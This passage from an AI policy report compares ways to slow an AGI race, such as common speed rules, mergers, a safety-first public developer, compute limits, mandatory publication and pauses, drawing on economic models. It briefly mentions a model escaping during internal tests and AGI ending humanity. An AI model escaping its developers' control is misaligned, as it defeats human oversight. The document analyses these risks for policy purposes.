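A government can also let companies develop AI but restrict where people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology whose dangers society discovers over time. They find it best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. For example, a government might let AI write advertisements this year, advise doctors in three years and control power stations only after that.

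Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that when a technology's potential harm is large and grows with its productivity, society should adopt it more slowly the faster it improves. A technology that improves faster can do more damage by the time people discover a danger, which may outweigh the extra benefit of using it sooner. Quartz's *The Economic Case for Slowing Down AI* reports that they tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular sectors. A tax alone is too blunt, because the same model can be harmless in an advertising agency and dangerous in a power station.

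Restrictions on use would also make the race less rewarding, since the winner could not sell to every industry immediately. But they would offer little protection against a model that escapes during internal tests, and they may delay the discovery of faults that appear only in ordinary use. Uncertain rules can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend manufacturers' liability.

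### The case for several competitors

A single AGI developer could become too powerful for anyone to control. Carvalho describes how governments might help create such power. In this scenario, governments want growth and fear China, so they exempt AI companies from planning, energy and data laws, help finance them, and limit competition to keep control of development. A few companies then supply much of the world's mental work. They could bring a country to a standstill by cutting off its service, or ruin a firm by refusing to deal with it.

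Carvalho also fears for democracy. Rulers have historically needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given ordinary people some bargaining power. If AI and robots could replace them, the people who controlled the machines would have less reason to pay for schools or respect elections. This is part of the unlikely worst case described in section 2.

Competition provides some protection. A country that lost access to one company's AI could buy from another, and an engineer who reported her employer's carelessness could still find work in the industry. Companies also have a commercial reason to find and publicise flaws in their rivals' models. They are less likely to expose a weakness they share with those rivals, although Daimler did reveal the carmakers' cartel described in section 5.

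But competition disperses power only while it lasts. If the first company to build AGI gained a permanent lead, the race would only determine which company became the monopolist, and it might favour the least careful one. A rule that slowed all the companies equally would not help any of them get there first. Fear of concentrated power is therefore a reason to keep several developers, but it can also be a reason to slow them down.

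### Fewer companies

In Gan's model, a monopolist would choose the same slow pace as several companies under a common rule, because it would have no rival to beat and would take into account all the danger to its own business. Two companies would still race. In a version of the model where each new company adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, companies sometimes race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still rises with each company added, from one to five.

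Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise find that mergers can help in some markets. But the evidence for mergers that leave two or three companies is weaker. In Polborn's earlier model, two companies were the most dangerous number under some conditions, and in the Chilean inspections most of the harm was already present with one competitor. A merger that reduces four companies to three might therefore make them little more careful.

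The harms of less competition would be more certain than the benefits. With fewer alternatives, customers would probably pay more, and the surviving companies would have more power over them and over governments. A regulator could cap a monopolist's prices, as many do for electricity networks, but it would depend on the monopolist for much of its information about AI.

### A public developer that puts safety first

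A government could instead compete with private companies by running its own AGI project without rushing. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful.

Section 4's example shows why private companies might respond. With a prize of 100, a disaster loss of 100 and a 60% risk of disaster, a company raced because it expected −20 from winning and −60 from losing to an equally reckless rival. If a public developer with a 5% risk is likely to win instead, the company expects only −5 from losing and would rather lose. A company that thinks its own risk is just 10% expects 80 from winning, so it still wants to win. But it expects only 85 more from winning than from losing to the public developer, compared with 140 more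 than from losing to the reckless rival.

A public developer would slow the race only if it had a real chance of winning. It would need chips and engineers comparable to those of the frontier companies, which plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. A small public laboratory could still publish safety research and build tools for languages with few paying customers.

A public developer may not be cautious either. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Such a project would speed up the race and give a government with an army direct control of AGI. A safer version would need outside inspectors, a legal duty to put safety first, and a legislature able to stop the project.

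### Limits on computing power

Limiting each company's chips would slow development but could also make it more dangerous. Two companies with 100 units of computing power each might use 60 to keep up with each other and 40 for safety. If a government cut both to 70 units and each still used 60 for fear of falling behind, each would have only 10 left for safety.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (section 4), giving each company more resources lowers the risk of disaster if the market is small enough for AGI to be worth having, and raises it otherwise. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

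Nobody knows which kind of market the AI companies are in. Their leaders say they expect AGI to bring great benefits, and if they are sincere, a simple cut in computing power could backfire because companies might sacrifice safety to maintain their speed. A limit on only the chips used to make models stronger is safer because it prevents that trade. It also leaves more chips for customers, whereas a limit on all chips would make AI scarcer and more expensive. Either limit might hold back the largest companies most, but it would give great power to the officials who set it.

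### Publishing every discovery

As section 8 explained, Gan finds that companies would have no reason to race if they all published their discoveries about capabilities immediately, but would have one again if they published late. In the main scenario, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by about 1.08, so with a three-month delay, a discovery could still improve its owner's odds by about 25%. Companies would also have a strong reason to keep their best ideas secret.

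Releasing an open-weight model is not enough, because the developer can keep the methods for building the next one to itself. Monitoring how much computing power a company uses for safety is not enough either, because it reveals none of the company's discoveries and lets the race continue.

Requiring open publication would spread access to AI and make it harder for one company to control it, although companies with the most chips would keep an advantage. It would also help criminals and foreign developers who ignored the rule. Companies could share safety methods with much less danger, but sharing only those would not remove the reward for being first.

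### Choosing between the alternatives

| Alternative | Care | Access | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule on speed | Higher, if companies obey | New abilities arrive later, but companies still compete on price | Companies stay closer together, but officials gain power |
| Fewer companies | Higher with one, uncertain with two or three | Probably worse | Much higher |
| Cautious public developer | Higher, if it stays near the frontier | Better for needs with few paying customers | Shifts from companies to the government |
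| Limit on all computing power | Higher or lower, depending on the market | Worse | Perhaps lower among companies, but officials gain power |
| Immediate publication | Higher if complete, but with more misuse | Better | Lower, except for owners of chips |

A common rule for all developers strikes the best balance, because it reduces the reward for rushing while still letting them compete for customers. A public developer could complement it by serving people the market neglects. Mergers are the hardest alternative to justify, since they are certain to concentrate power but may not make development more careful.

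A common rule may not be feasible. Carvalho points out that the six-month pause requested in an open letter of March 2023 never happened. He expects governments to avoid slowing AI because they are competing with China and need growth to pay for pensions and health care. He wrote this in January 2025, before the heads of several AI companies called for pacing AI development, but his reasons still apply.

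A short pause would be easier to agree on than a permanent limit. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to arrive, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Even if AGI would prevent every death, a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of AGI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. An automatic end date would reduce the danger of the pause becoming permanent, though governments could still agree to extend it.
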